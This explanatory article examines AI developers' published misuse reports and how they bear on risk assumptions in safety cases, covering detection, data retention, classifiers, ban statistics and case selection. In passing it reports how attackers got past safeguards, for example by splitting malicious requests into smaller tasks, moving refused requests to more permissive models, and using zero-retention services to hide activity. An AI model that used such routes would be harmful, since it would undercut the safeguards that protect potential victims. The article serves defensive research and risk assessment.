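# AI developers' misuse reports as evidence for risk assumptions

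## Assumptions about attackers and the reports that test them

Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish threat reports on people who used their models for crime, espionage or propaganda. A typical report describes what someone tried to do with the model and how the company responded, usually by closing the accounts. The companies write these reports mainly for other security teams and for governments, but they are also useful for risk assessment. Anyone who judges whether a model is safe enough to release has to make many assumptions about the people who might abuse it, such as how skilled they are, how much time and money they have, and what they already manage without AI. These assumptions go out of date, and outsiders have few ways to notice when they do.

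### Safety arguments and risk premises

A safety argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the risk from an AI system is acceptable. A safety case is a formal version of this argument, written by the developer, and has long been used in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which made people in several industries doubt that following design rules was enough to make a system safe. A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues otherwise. It states objectives (what "safe enough" means here), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold, including assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, the developer allows for a year of improvement in how people prompt a model and equip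 it with tools, and must write a new case once real improvements have used up that allowance.

Safety cases have gained ground in AI, although some engineers object that they give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and nearly as hard to review. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that safety cases appear in leading developers' safety policies and in international research agendas. Less formal versions also count. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make a "strong argument" that their systems do not add much to the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic treats this as a goal and has not committed to it unconditionally.

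A safety argument needs more than tests of the model. If a test shows that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, the danger depends on who would ask it to, whether they could have found the flaw anyway, and whether they would know what to do next. A risk premise is a claim like these about the outside world that a safety argument or risk assessment takes as true. Sometimes a premise is part of the definition of the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that considers only "net new" outcomes, which a given attacker could not already bring about at that scale or cost with existing tools. Applying this definition requires a view of what attackers can already do.

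### An example from cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It uses an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even with every safeguard off. The paper divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that defenders understand and currently observe, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody knows yet. For conventional attacks, it presents risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no security knowledge, wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model cannot raise this person to the next level, the "cybersecurity apprentice" with one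 to three years in the profession. Since nobody can test that on a real power grid, the developer gives the model puzzles that require breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string, then checks that its score stays below the mark for an apprentice.

Most of the work in this chain goes into testing the model, but several of its links are claims about attackers. When choosing risk models, Goemans and colleagues have the developer test the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works only if the developer knows which attacks are easy, and Goemans and colleagues concede that some methods may be secret for national security reasons. The attacker profiles also contain assumptions, such as that a technical non-expert has a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Someone using stolen access to a model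 has no such budget constraint, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a political hacker who worked with stolen access keys.

The pass mark is another such claim, because the developer cannot tell what score would mean real help without knowing how an analyst or an apprentice performs with only a search engine. Experiments with volunteers can provide a figure, though volunteers lack the motives and constraints of criminals. The developer must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker would, but some attackers hide their improvements, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws that it can use to train the model further.

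Developers cannot test for novel attacks, because nobody can list them in advance. In place of test results, Goemans and colleagues have the developer commit to monitoring the model's use and the wider threat landscape, revising the safety case if something new turns up, and being able to take the model offline quickly. They noted in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to novel cyberattacks. They also wrote that the plan could fail because harm might occur before monitoring can catch it, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Threat reports are one visible product of the monitoring that this half of the argument depends on.

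An inability argument suits only a model too weak to be dangerous. For a stronger model, a developer can argue instead that its safeguards hold attackers off. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a worked example. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and the developer then estimates how much real misuse that effort would deter. This argument also needs assumptions about attackers, but different ones, about how persistent they are and how many will try.

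Any of these assumptions can become false even if the model doesn't change. Safety engineers in other fields know this problem, and *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) lists outdated assumptions about the operating environment among the reasons evidence may stop supporting a claim. The problem is worse in AI because attackers have good reason to change that environment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which covers models used inside the companies that build them, identifies arguments from a lack of means as the most likely to weaken as models improve. It is sensible for developers to write down in advance what evidence would invalidate an assumption. Anthropic did this for a set of assumptions in its February 2026 Risk Report. One was that no major government relies on its model Claude heavily enough for the model to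 sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic wrote that this assumption would be invalidated by credible signs of any language model having such a role in a major government that uses Claude.

### Three kinds of premise

What it takes to overturn a premise depends on its form.

An existence premise is a claim that something never happens or cannot be done. A single well-established case refutes it, even an unusual one. Establishing such a case is difficult because it has to fit every term in the premise.

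A frequency premise concerns how common something is or how fast it is changing. Cases alone cannot refute it, however many there are, because that requires both a count and the exposure, which is the amount of use or opportunity from which cases could arise. If a company bans 50 accounts for some abuse in one year and 100 in the next, while its user base doubles, the number of bans per user has not changed. If the company also got better at catching people, the true rate of abuse may have fallen.

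An absence premise rests mainly on the lack of known cases, so it is only as strong as the chance that a case would have become known. Let *p* be the probability that a case exists before anyone looks, and *d* the probability that a real case would come to light. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a case exists is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). If *p* is 20 per cent and *d* is 90 per cent, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If *d* is 20 per cent, the probability only falls to about 17 per cent. An absence premise is therefore false if somebody finds a case, but it can also lose its support, though it may still be true, if the search turns out to have been much weaker than people had thought.

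Three premises, written for this reference as illustrations and not taken from any developer, show the difference:

- A. An attacker without professional skill cannot complete a multi-stage network intrusion with AI help.
- B. Few AI-using attackers use models inside networks they have already entered, and the share is stable.
- C. No one is making serious use of AI towards a biological weapon.

Premise A is an existence premise, so a single case could refute it. "Without professional skill" can mean anyone below Goemans and colleagues' apprentice level, and "multi-stage" means that the attacker must get in, move around and reach a goal such as stealing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a novice who built malicious software well beyond their own ability. This comes close to refuting A but does not, because building a tool is not an intrusion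 and the company had not confirmed that anyone deployed the software. By September 2026 Anthropic was writing that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", which contradicts A almost word for word. Whether any case behind that statement refutes A depends on what the company could establish about the operator's skill and what happened on the victim's network.

B contains two premises about frequency, one about the size of a share and one about its growth, since a small share could still be growing. Testing them requires dividing the number of attackers who use a model for the steps after a break-in by the number of all attackers who use models, using the same method for at least two periods. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiles five state-linked groups and classes the requests of two of them as help with operating commands,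 a category it connects with activity after a break-in. These two groups out of five can't be used to estimate the share, because Microsoft chose the five to illustrate the behaviour it most wanted the industry to track. Anthropic has since analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which is a proper count, but only of accounts the company caught.

C is an absence premise, and its meaning depends on the word "serious". Anthropic's September 2026 report lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted activity, so "serious" has to mean something like a sustained effort by people with a real chance of success, rather than any attempt at all. A careful group of that kind would also try hardest to avoid detection. C is the only one of the three that concerns a core threat in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic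 Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists those threats as AI autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, and finds it odd that cyberattacks are missing.

### The vocabulary of a threat report

Threat reports borrow their terms from cybersecurity, and an invented case can introduce them. Three people defraud the payroll staff of shipping companies. They hold eleven accounts with an AI developer and have its model write emails that appear to come from each company's bank and link to a fake login page.

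The three people together are one threat actor, the term for a person or group carrying out malicious activity, even though eleven accounts were banned. Sending a deceptive email to steal a password is a technique, meaning a type of attacker behaviour that has a standard description and an identifier in a shared catalogue. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the best-known catalogues, which let two companies tell that they are describing the same behaviour. The address of the fake login page is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that lets others check whether the attack reached them. If a shipping company finds the address in its network logs, somebody on its staff probably clicked the link.

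Next the developer notices that the three keep office hours in one time zone and reuse a server from an older fraud, and it concludes with moderate confidence that they belong to a known criminal gang. This judgement, called the attribution, can be wrong even if everything else in the report is right. Attributions in real reports vary a good deal in firmness. Microsoft linked one of its five groups, Forest Blizzard, to a numbered unit of Russian military intelligence, while Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a commercial propaganda operation looked like the work of a state-affiliated campaign but that it had not confirmed this. Other researchers track Forest Blizzard's activity as APT28 or Fancy Bear, so a reader who tallies names across reports may count one actor three times.

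Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieved with AI and what they would have achieved without it. Suppose the gang stole three passwords a month before it started using AI and now steals nine. In the month it started, it also bought a better list of addresses, which would have brought in two more passwords on its own. The uplift is then four passwords a month, not six. The example is invented, so the number stolen without AI can be stipulated, but an investigator would have to guess it.

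"Uplift" also has narrower and wider meanings. Goemans and colleagues use it only when AI raises an actor to the level of a more capable tier. Anthropic uses it for how much more harm an actor did with AI than without, and looks at speed, scale and depth. The payroll gang is no more skilled than before, so it got no uplift by the first definition, though it got plenty by the second. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks. Until a safety case has such a framework, a threat report can describe a real increase in harm that the safety case has no way to include.

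### How public reporting began

OpenAI published the first of these reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, on 14 February 2024, giving information sharing and transparency as its reasons. Microsoft published a companion account of the same five groups. OpenAI followed with a report on covert propaganda that May. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI was the first AI research lab to publish such reports, and that it did so to support efforts by governments and industry to prevent abuse. Google's series began with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) dates to 29 January 2025. Google said that most discussion of the subject was theoretical and did not necessarily reflect what attackers were doing,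 and it aimed to close that gap. Anthropic released a report labelled March 2025 on 23 April 2025, intending to protect its users, prevent abuse of its services and share what it had learned. None of the three companies gave testing a safety argument as an aim, although OpenAI wrote that cases of abuse would inform its safeguards.

The early reports nonetheless contained findings that a risk assessor could easily have adopted as premises. OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work beyond what non-AI tools already made possible. Google saw government-backed groups becoming more productive but no sign of novel capabilities. Google (2025) updated this finding within the year, reporting on 5 November 2025 that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations.

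## How developers detect and investigate misuse

A developer can report only the misuse it detects, and detection usually starts with a stored record of what someone asked a model to do. Automated checks flag some records, analysts investigate some of the flags, and developers publish a few of the resulting cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work roughly this way, but they differ in what records they keep, who may read them and what else they know about an attack.

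### Logs and automated checks

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. The logs can include prompts, responses and scores from automated checks. Google Cloud also logs prompts and responses, and warns that customers may be unable to opt out for some features it calls "Advanced AI", a group that includes Anthropic's models. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans. In June 2026 it began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, though it has since made large exceptions. Thirty days is short for some investigations, because if a tip arrives six weeks after the event, any conversation that no system flagged has probably been deleted.

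The next step is automated screening. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores text for signs of a particular kind of abuse. A probe does a similar job by reading the main model's internal activity. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. These checks can block a request, flag it for human review, or do both. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a mosquito-borne virus. Because the application named a military research institute, analysts investigated further and found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

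Checks on single exchanges tend to miss abuse that looks innocent in small pieces. Nimmo and colleagues describe a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be part of a crime or of ordinary work. In an extreme example from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the instructions behind them looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less well once the user split the work into smaller tasks.

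Some misses result from deliberate design choices. Anthropic aimed its biological classifier at information that would help novices make known weapons, so two projects on new toxins went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic judged that a stricter classifier would also have blocked legitimate drug research.

OpenAI and Anthropic now want to check many exchanges together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a defender, and only the combination is suspicious. To connect them, somebody has to store the first conversation until the second one happens.

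### Accounts, tips and investigations

A developer also knows how a user pays, where they connect from and which other accounts share those details. Anthropic uses this information to find networks of accounts that resell access, and it can demand proof of identity from a suspicious user and ban anyone who does not provide it. Nimmo and colleagues describe a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent deceptive messages to victims. Account signals work even when nobody is allowed to read the conversations, but they are better for detecting concealment than harm. A student who bypasses a regional block to do homework can look much like a spy, while a criminal with a genuine account and a valid bank card may look like any other customer.

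Tips can expose cases that a company's own systems missed. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a returning offender, which led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya. A research group that tracks Russia's Wagner organisation led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) credits public reporting and private exchanges with other investigators in the case of North Koreans who use Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. Tips are more likely to expose operations that outsiders already follow. Propaganda has to appear in public to work, so journalists and researchers can find it, but outsiders may never hear of a person who plans an attack alone.

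An analyst starts from a flag or a tip and tries to establish what the user was doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. One man in Bangladesh, for example, had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Analysts can see much less of what happens outside the developer's own platform. Anthropic can't follow a propaganda operation in its own data once the operation goes live, so it uses public sources and data from other platforms to see what happened next. OpenAI likewise could not verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer did with the code that ChatGPT had helped to write.

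Google is better placed to investigate misuse because it can also draw on evidence from victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses information from Gemini, Google's own research and Mandiant, the part of the company that investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffered them. Google can therefore start from a victim's network and work back to the attacker's tools, and its reports cover AI tools that other companies made. However, Mandiant learns of a break-in only if the victim noticed something and called for help.

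Analysts also choose where to look. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This kind of search can find a government laboratory but would probably miss an amateur with no institutional ties.

Developers next try to attribute the misuse, and their success depends heavily on the suspect's mistakes. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. Attribution is weaker when people are more careful. Nimmo and colleagues found Korean-language accounts whose activity fitted what other researchers know about North Korean groups, but OpenAI could not attribute the accounts itself. Skill used to be another clue, because only some groups could run a complicated operation, but Anthropic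 no longer considers it reliable.

### Bans and notices

Anthropic's published cases nearly always end with closed accounts. OpenAI may also warn a user or restrict part of a service. Google Cloud, whose customers are usually businesses, may first ask the customer to explain, and may suspend service if the behaviour continues or is severe.

A ban may not stop an operation. The people behind the virus-research platform returned within days under new identities. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write surveillance software for the state intelligence service, and the finished system ran on local machines that Anthropic could not reach. After a ban, the developer may also lose sight of the actor unless it recognises their next account.

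The last step is to tell others about the misuse. After disrupting a group of data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters gang, Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and victims. In the dating-app case, it gave details to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps, and to the AI companies whose models the studio had also used. A developer can warn only the victims it can identify, and a hacked company named in the logs is easier to identify than a dating-app user who appears only by first name.

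### What developers cannot see

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI approves such customers individually. They may have reasons other than secrecy, because OpenAI requires zero retention or a similar control from customers who want their data stored in most regions outside the United States. Automated checks still run on this traffic, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing checks examine each interaction separately.

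Anthropic tried to close this gap for its strongest models with the 30-day rule. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, it called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over several requests and correctly expected customers to dislike it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic was backing away from the rule by 2 September. Even under the rule, customers with zero retention could keep using earlier Claude models on their old terms.

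Both companies have since turned to systems that check stored conversations without letting their own staff read them. OpenAI receives an alert that gives only the category and severity of the problem, while the customer gets the details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends flags straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce this system in phases from autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero retention on two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until the system was ready.

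This should work well against someone using a bank's stolen login details, because the bank's own security team will see the alert. It works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. It also leaves less material for threat reports, because a category and a severity score may justify a ban but cannot show what the attacker did. Neither company says what share of its traffic has zero retention, so the size of the gap is unknown, but misusers do exploit it. The virus-research platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

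A cloud company, rather than the company that writes the report, may hold the evidence for a case of Claude misuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and when a customer turns on retention through Amazon's or Google's service, the data stays in that company's systems. Google Cloud says that both Google and the model's maker run automated checks on the logs, but it names authorised Google employees as the people who may assess a flagged prompt. Customers can also arrange zero retention on Google's service, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

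When someone uses a stolen access key, the developer may see everything they do but blame the wrong person. A key is a code that lets software use a paid account, so whatever a thief does with it appears under the owner's name. The political hacker mentioned earlier worked for a month using only stolen keys, and the data thieves used one victim's key for about three weeks. Resale causes similar confusion because many people share one account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

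The best evidence of how much traffic can pass through fraudulent accounts comes from distillation campaigns, which collect one model's answers to train another. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic bans accounts when it recognises such a campaign, so a total this large suggests that the bans were slow to take effect. The total does not measure how much similar traffic Anthropic never recognised.

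The largest blind spot may be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately without leaving anything in a developer's logs. Companies learn about this use only from people who also used a commercial model. The Malian surveillance system ran on local models, and a Chinese military researcher who built targeting software with Claude had a privately hosted model working alongside it. Anthropic would have had no record of either case if the people involved had used only private models. Nobody can estimate from such cases how many people use only private models.

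Many operations use models from several companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third to make pictures. OpenAI and Anthropic each caught the same propaganda actor at different times, and Nimmo and colleagues could link the two cases only because Anthropic had published its own in detail. When the work is split, a developer with strong safeguards may see a milder version of an operation than the one that took place. If Claude would refuse a request, the virus-research platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, and researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu moved from Fable to models whose safeguards they thought weaker.

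### Privacy limits and new classifiers

Most conversations with AI models are innocent and many are private, so companies restrict who may read them. For the models under its retention rule, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the conversation after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty applies. OpenAI has an option that lets its staff read flagged content from a zero-retention customer to investigate severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which could alert someone who is misusing the model.

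These rules protect users, but they also mean that classifiers strongly influence what analysts find. Analysts who mostly open flagged conversations will mostly find abuse that classifiers were trained to recognise, though they might discover kinds nobody had thought of if they could browse freely. Child sexual abuse images are an exception to the usual privacy terms. The law requires OpenAI to report them, and the company keeps suspected images for manual review even from customers with zero retention.

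A new classifier can change the number of misuse cases a developer finds even when the amount of misuse stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 accounts commit some kind of fraud every six months. If a classifier catches 10 per cent of them, the developer bans 100. If a better one catches 30 per cent, the developer bans 300, three times as many, although the amount of fraud is the same. The count can also fall without any drop in fraud if offenders learn to avoid the classifier.

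Real figures show the effect on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Hash-matching, which can recognise only known images, produced 12,614 of them. A classifier that looks for new images produced another 2,018, so without the classifier the total would have been about 13 per cent lower for the same uploads.

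Investigations can also improve detection. In a 2025 case with at least 17 potential victims, a criminal used Claude to extort money from organisations whose data he had stolen. Anthropic then began building a classifier for that type of activity. This makes later extortionists who work in the same way more likely to be caught, so a second or third case would be weak evidence that the method is spreading. Similarly, Anthropic described conventional weapons development as a new category of misuse in September 2026, and most of those cases came from internal investigations into suspected weapons work. The cases may have appeared because people started using Claude for this purpose or because Anthropic started looking for it.

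### Enforcement totals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026). It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025).

The eightfold rise in bans does not show that malicious use rose eightfold. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, and it bans people for much besides crime and espionage. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists being under 18 and opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds. The kinds of bans included in the total may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but since January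 2026 it has also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If the scope changed and not just the wording, the older and newer totals do not measure the same thing.

The totals also count accounts rather than operations, and one operation can hold thousands of accounts. But the fraudulent networks in Anthropic's September 2026 report explain little of the increase, since each had at most a few thousand accounts and the total rose by about ten million. Some bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000, or about 11 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in late 2024. Nobody knows how many wrongly banned users never appealed.

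OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for banned accounts. For the first half of 2026, it lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests, along with 126,597 child-safety reports. OpenAI's count of child-safety reports is more than eight times Anthropic's, but this does not mean that ChatGPT attracts more abuse per user, because the two companies have different numbers of users, allow different kinds of uploads and search for illegal images in different ways.

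These totals are almost useless as evidence for a risk assumption about hackers. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber abuse and later analysed equal less than 0.1% of the number it banned in the second half of 2025 alone, so cyber abuse could double or disappear without visibly changing the total.

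## Which cases OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

Developers publish only a small part of the misuse they find, so their choice of cases determines much of what outsiders learn. By late 2026, the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave quite different impressions of what attackers do with AI.

### The three series in late 2026

OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda operation. Anthropic's latest is its September 2026 report. Google's latest, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, was at the top of Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page in early September and covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

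| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, November 2025 to October 2026 | At least six | Two | At least four |
| Period each report covers | Not fixed | Nine months in the latest | About three months |
| Subjects in 2026 | Propaganda, scams, targeting of individuals, copying of OpenAI's models | Hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, copying of models | Hacking, malware, deceptive messages, copying of models |
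| Main evidence | Users' conversations and accounts, public posts | Users' conversations and accounts, public sources | Investigations of break-ins, Gemini, Google's own research |

OpenAI's reports now cover fewer cases. Its June 2025 report, by Nimmo and colleagues, described ten, including propaganda, cyber threats and deceptive job schemes. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has seven, and each later report has one or two. Short reports can reach other security teams sooner, but they make the overall mix of misuse harder to see.

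Anthropic published nothing in its series between November 2025 and September 2026, so a case from December could have gone unpublished for nine months. The introduction to its September report refers to the past eight months and the hacking section to the past six, though both cover cases from December to August. This discrepancy would matter mainly to someone trying to calculate a rate.

Anthropic gives a lot of technical detail. Its account of a Russian espionage operation includes one operator's alias, the names of the malware and a set of indicators of compromise. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group.

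OpenAI names operations rather than actors, and usually says how confident it is about their country of origin. In February it described accounts whose users claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China and kept mainland office hours. Its June report and August post don't list indicators of compromise, but they include screenshots and the names of fake institutions, which help social media companies and researchers find the rest of a campaign. Google's attributions can be broad too. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), which summarises his team's May report for Google, refers to suspected "Russia-nexus" actors.

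Anthropic has the clearest rule of the three companies for choosing cases. It picks the "most notable and novel" activity and warns that these cases aren't typical. OpenAI gives no such rule in its June report or its August post, but it also seems to prefer unusual cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operation was more elaborate than any Russian operation OpenAI had disrupted before. About six weeks later, OpenAI reported a Russian front organisation that employed real researchers in Latin America, apparently without telling them who they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the most complex attempt of its kind. Google's February issue likewise emphasises what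 its Threat Intelligence Group calls early indicators and offensive proofs of concept.

### How the choice of cases shapes the picture

OpenAI's February report covers two scams, four propaganda operations and one operation that targeted individual Americans, but no network intrusions. Someone who read only this report would think AI misuse is mainly large-scale deception.

One of the scams, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", came from Cambodia and posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, and workers then used ChatGPT to write messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. The scammers' messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

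OpenAI concluded from its February cases that AI-written content did not decide whether an operation succeeded. In one propaganda campaign, some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more. This is useful evidence about propaganda, which needs an audience, but it doesn't apply to hacking, because malicious code can work without one.

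In one case from OpenAI's February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines. OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation, but the case is weak evidence of uplift from ChatGPT because ChatGPT did very little.

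Anthropic's September report gives a different impression, partly because it includes hacking. In the Russian operation, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote it until the products no longer did. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic writes that in most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack rather than just answering questions. But Anthropic chose which operations to include, so this may not hold for most hackers who use Claude. Apart from one case of copying, the selected cases also don't include misuse of Anthropic's strongest models.

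Google's work with victims reveals threats that OpenAI and Anthropic would not easily see, such as malware that changes its behaviour while it runs, which Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025. Larsen's summary of the May report adds the first known criminal use of a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about) that Google believes someone developed with AI. But victims of romance scams don't hire Mandiant, so Google's incident investigations will tend to miss the kind of crime that is common in OpenAI's reports.

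### Old methods and unskilled attackers

In an October 2025 OpenAI report, Nimmo and colleagues found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. A risk assessor who assumes that unskilled attackers can't carry out sophisticated attacks might keep or drop that assumption depending on which report they read.

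The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI described methods and Anthropic described the people needed to use them. A single criminal who breaks into dozens of companies with AI help may do the work of a team using only familiar techniques. Anthropic writes that opportunistic data theft existed before AI and has since grown in scale and severity. In the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, OpenAI's finding would support the part about novel attacks, while Anthropic's would weaken the part about conventional ones.

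Even so, the companies differ a good deal in emphasis. This may be because attackers changed between the two reports, because the companies' products or customers differ, or because the companies chose different kinds of cases.

Time explains some of the difference. Anthropic says that the campaigns in its September report would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. It also says that the way of working it documented in a suspected state espionage campaign in November 2025 has spread to every class of actor it investigated. Google's reports moved in the same direction, from productivity gains in January 2025 to new malware in November and then, in May 2026, to what Google Threat Intelligence Group called "industrial-scale" use. (The issue in between, from February, again emphasised productivity.)

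But Google announced its change only about a month after OpenAI's October 2025 report, and attackers can't have changed that much in that time. OpenAI's tone had also hardly changed a year later. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its October 2026 cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Both cases were propaganda, so they can't show whether OpenAI would now say the same about hacking.

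Differences between the companies' products may also affect which cases they publish. The Russian group automated its work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can act on a computer. In most of OpenAI's published cases, people typed requests into ChatGPT and used the text elsewhere. However, OpenAI also sells API access, which the Cambodian dating scam used for automation. Anthropic says that anyone can now download attack software that does much of what the espionage campaign's custom system did, so the features of one company's product are unlikely to fully explain the difference.

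It is harder to test whether the companies attract different customers. ChatGPT is a general consumer product, and a few workers in the Cambodian scam asked it for tax advice. Hackers may prefer Claude for programming, but the threat reports do not compare the two companies' users. They do show some overlap, since Anthropic also finds fraud and propaganda, and OpenAI reported hacking cases in 2025. If different customers were the main reason OpenAI's 2026 reports include no intrusions, hackers would have had to abandon its models within a few months.

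OpenAI included cyber cases in June and October 2025, but its six reports from February to October 2026 contain no network intrusions. OpenAI's choice of cases is a better explanation for that absence. It may have handled intrusions privately, published them elsewhere or decided that they were not interesting enough. Anthropic prefers novel cases, which makes intrusions more likely to appear in its reports.

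A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of which cases to publish can matter. Suppose that two companies each find 200 hacking operations, and that AI runs most of the attack in 10 of them and only gives advice in the other 190. If one company publishes its 10 most novel cases, and those are the 10 that AI mostly ran, AI runs most of the attack in every published case. If the other publishes 10 cases chosen at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that AI only gives advice in all of them. The companies would seem to have found different kinds of misuse, even though their findings were the same.

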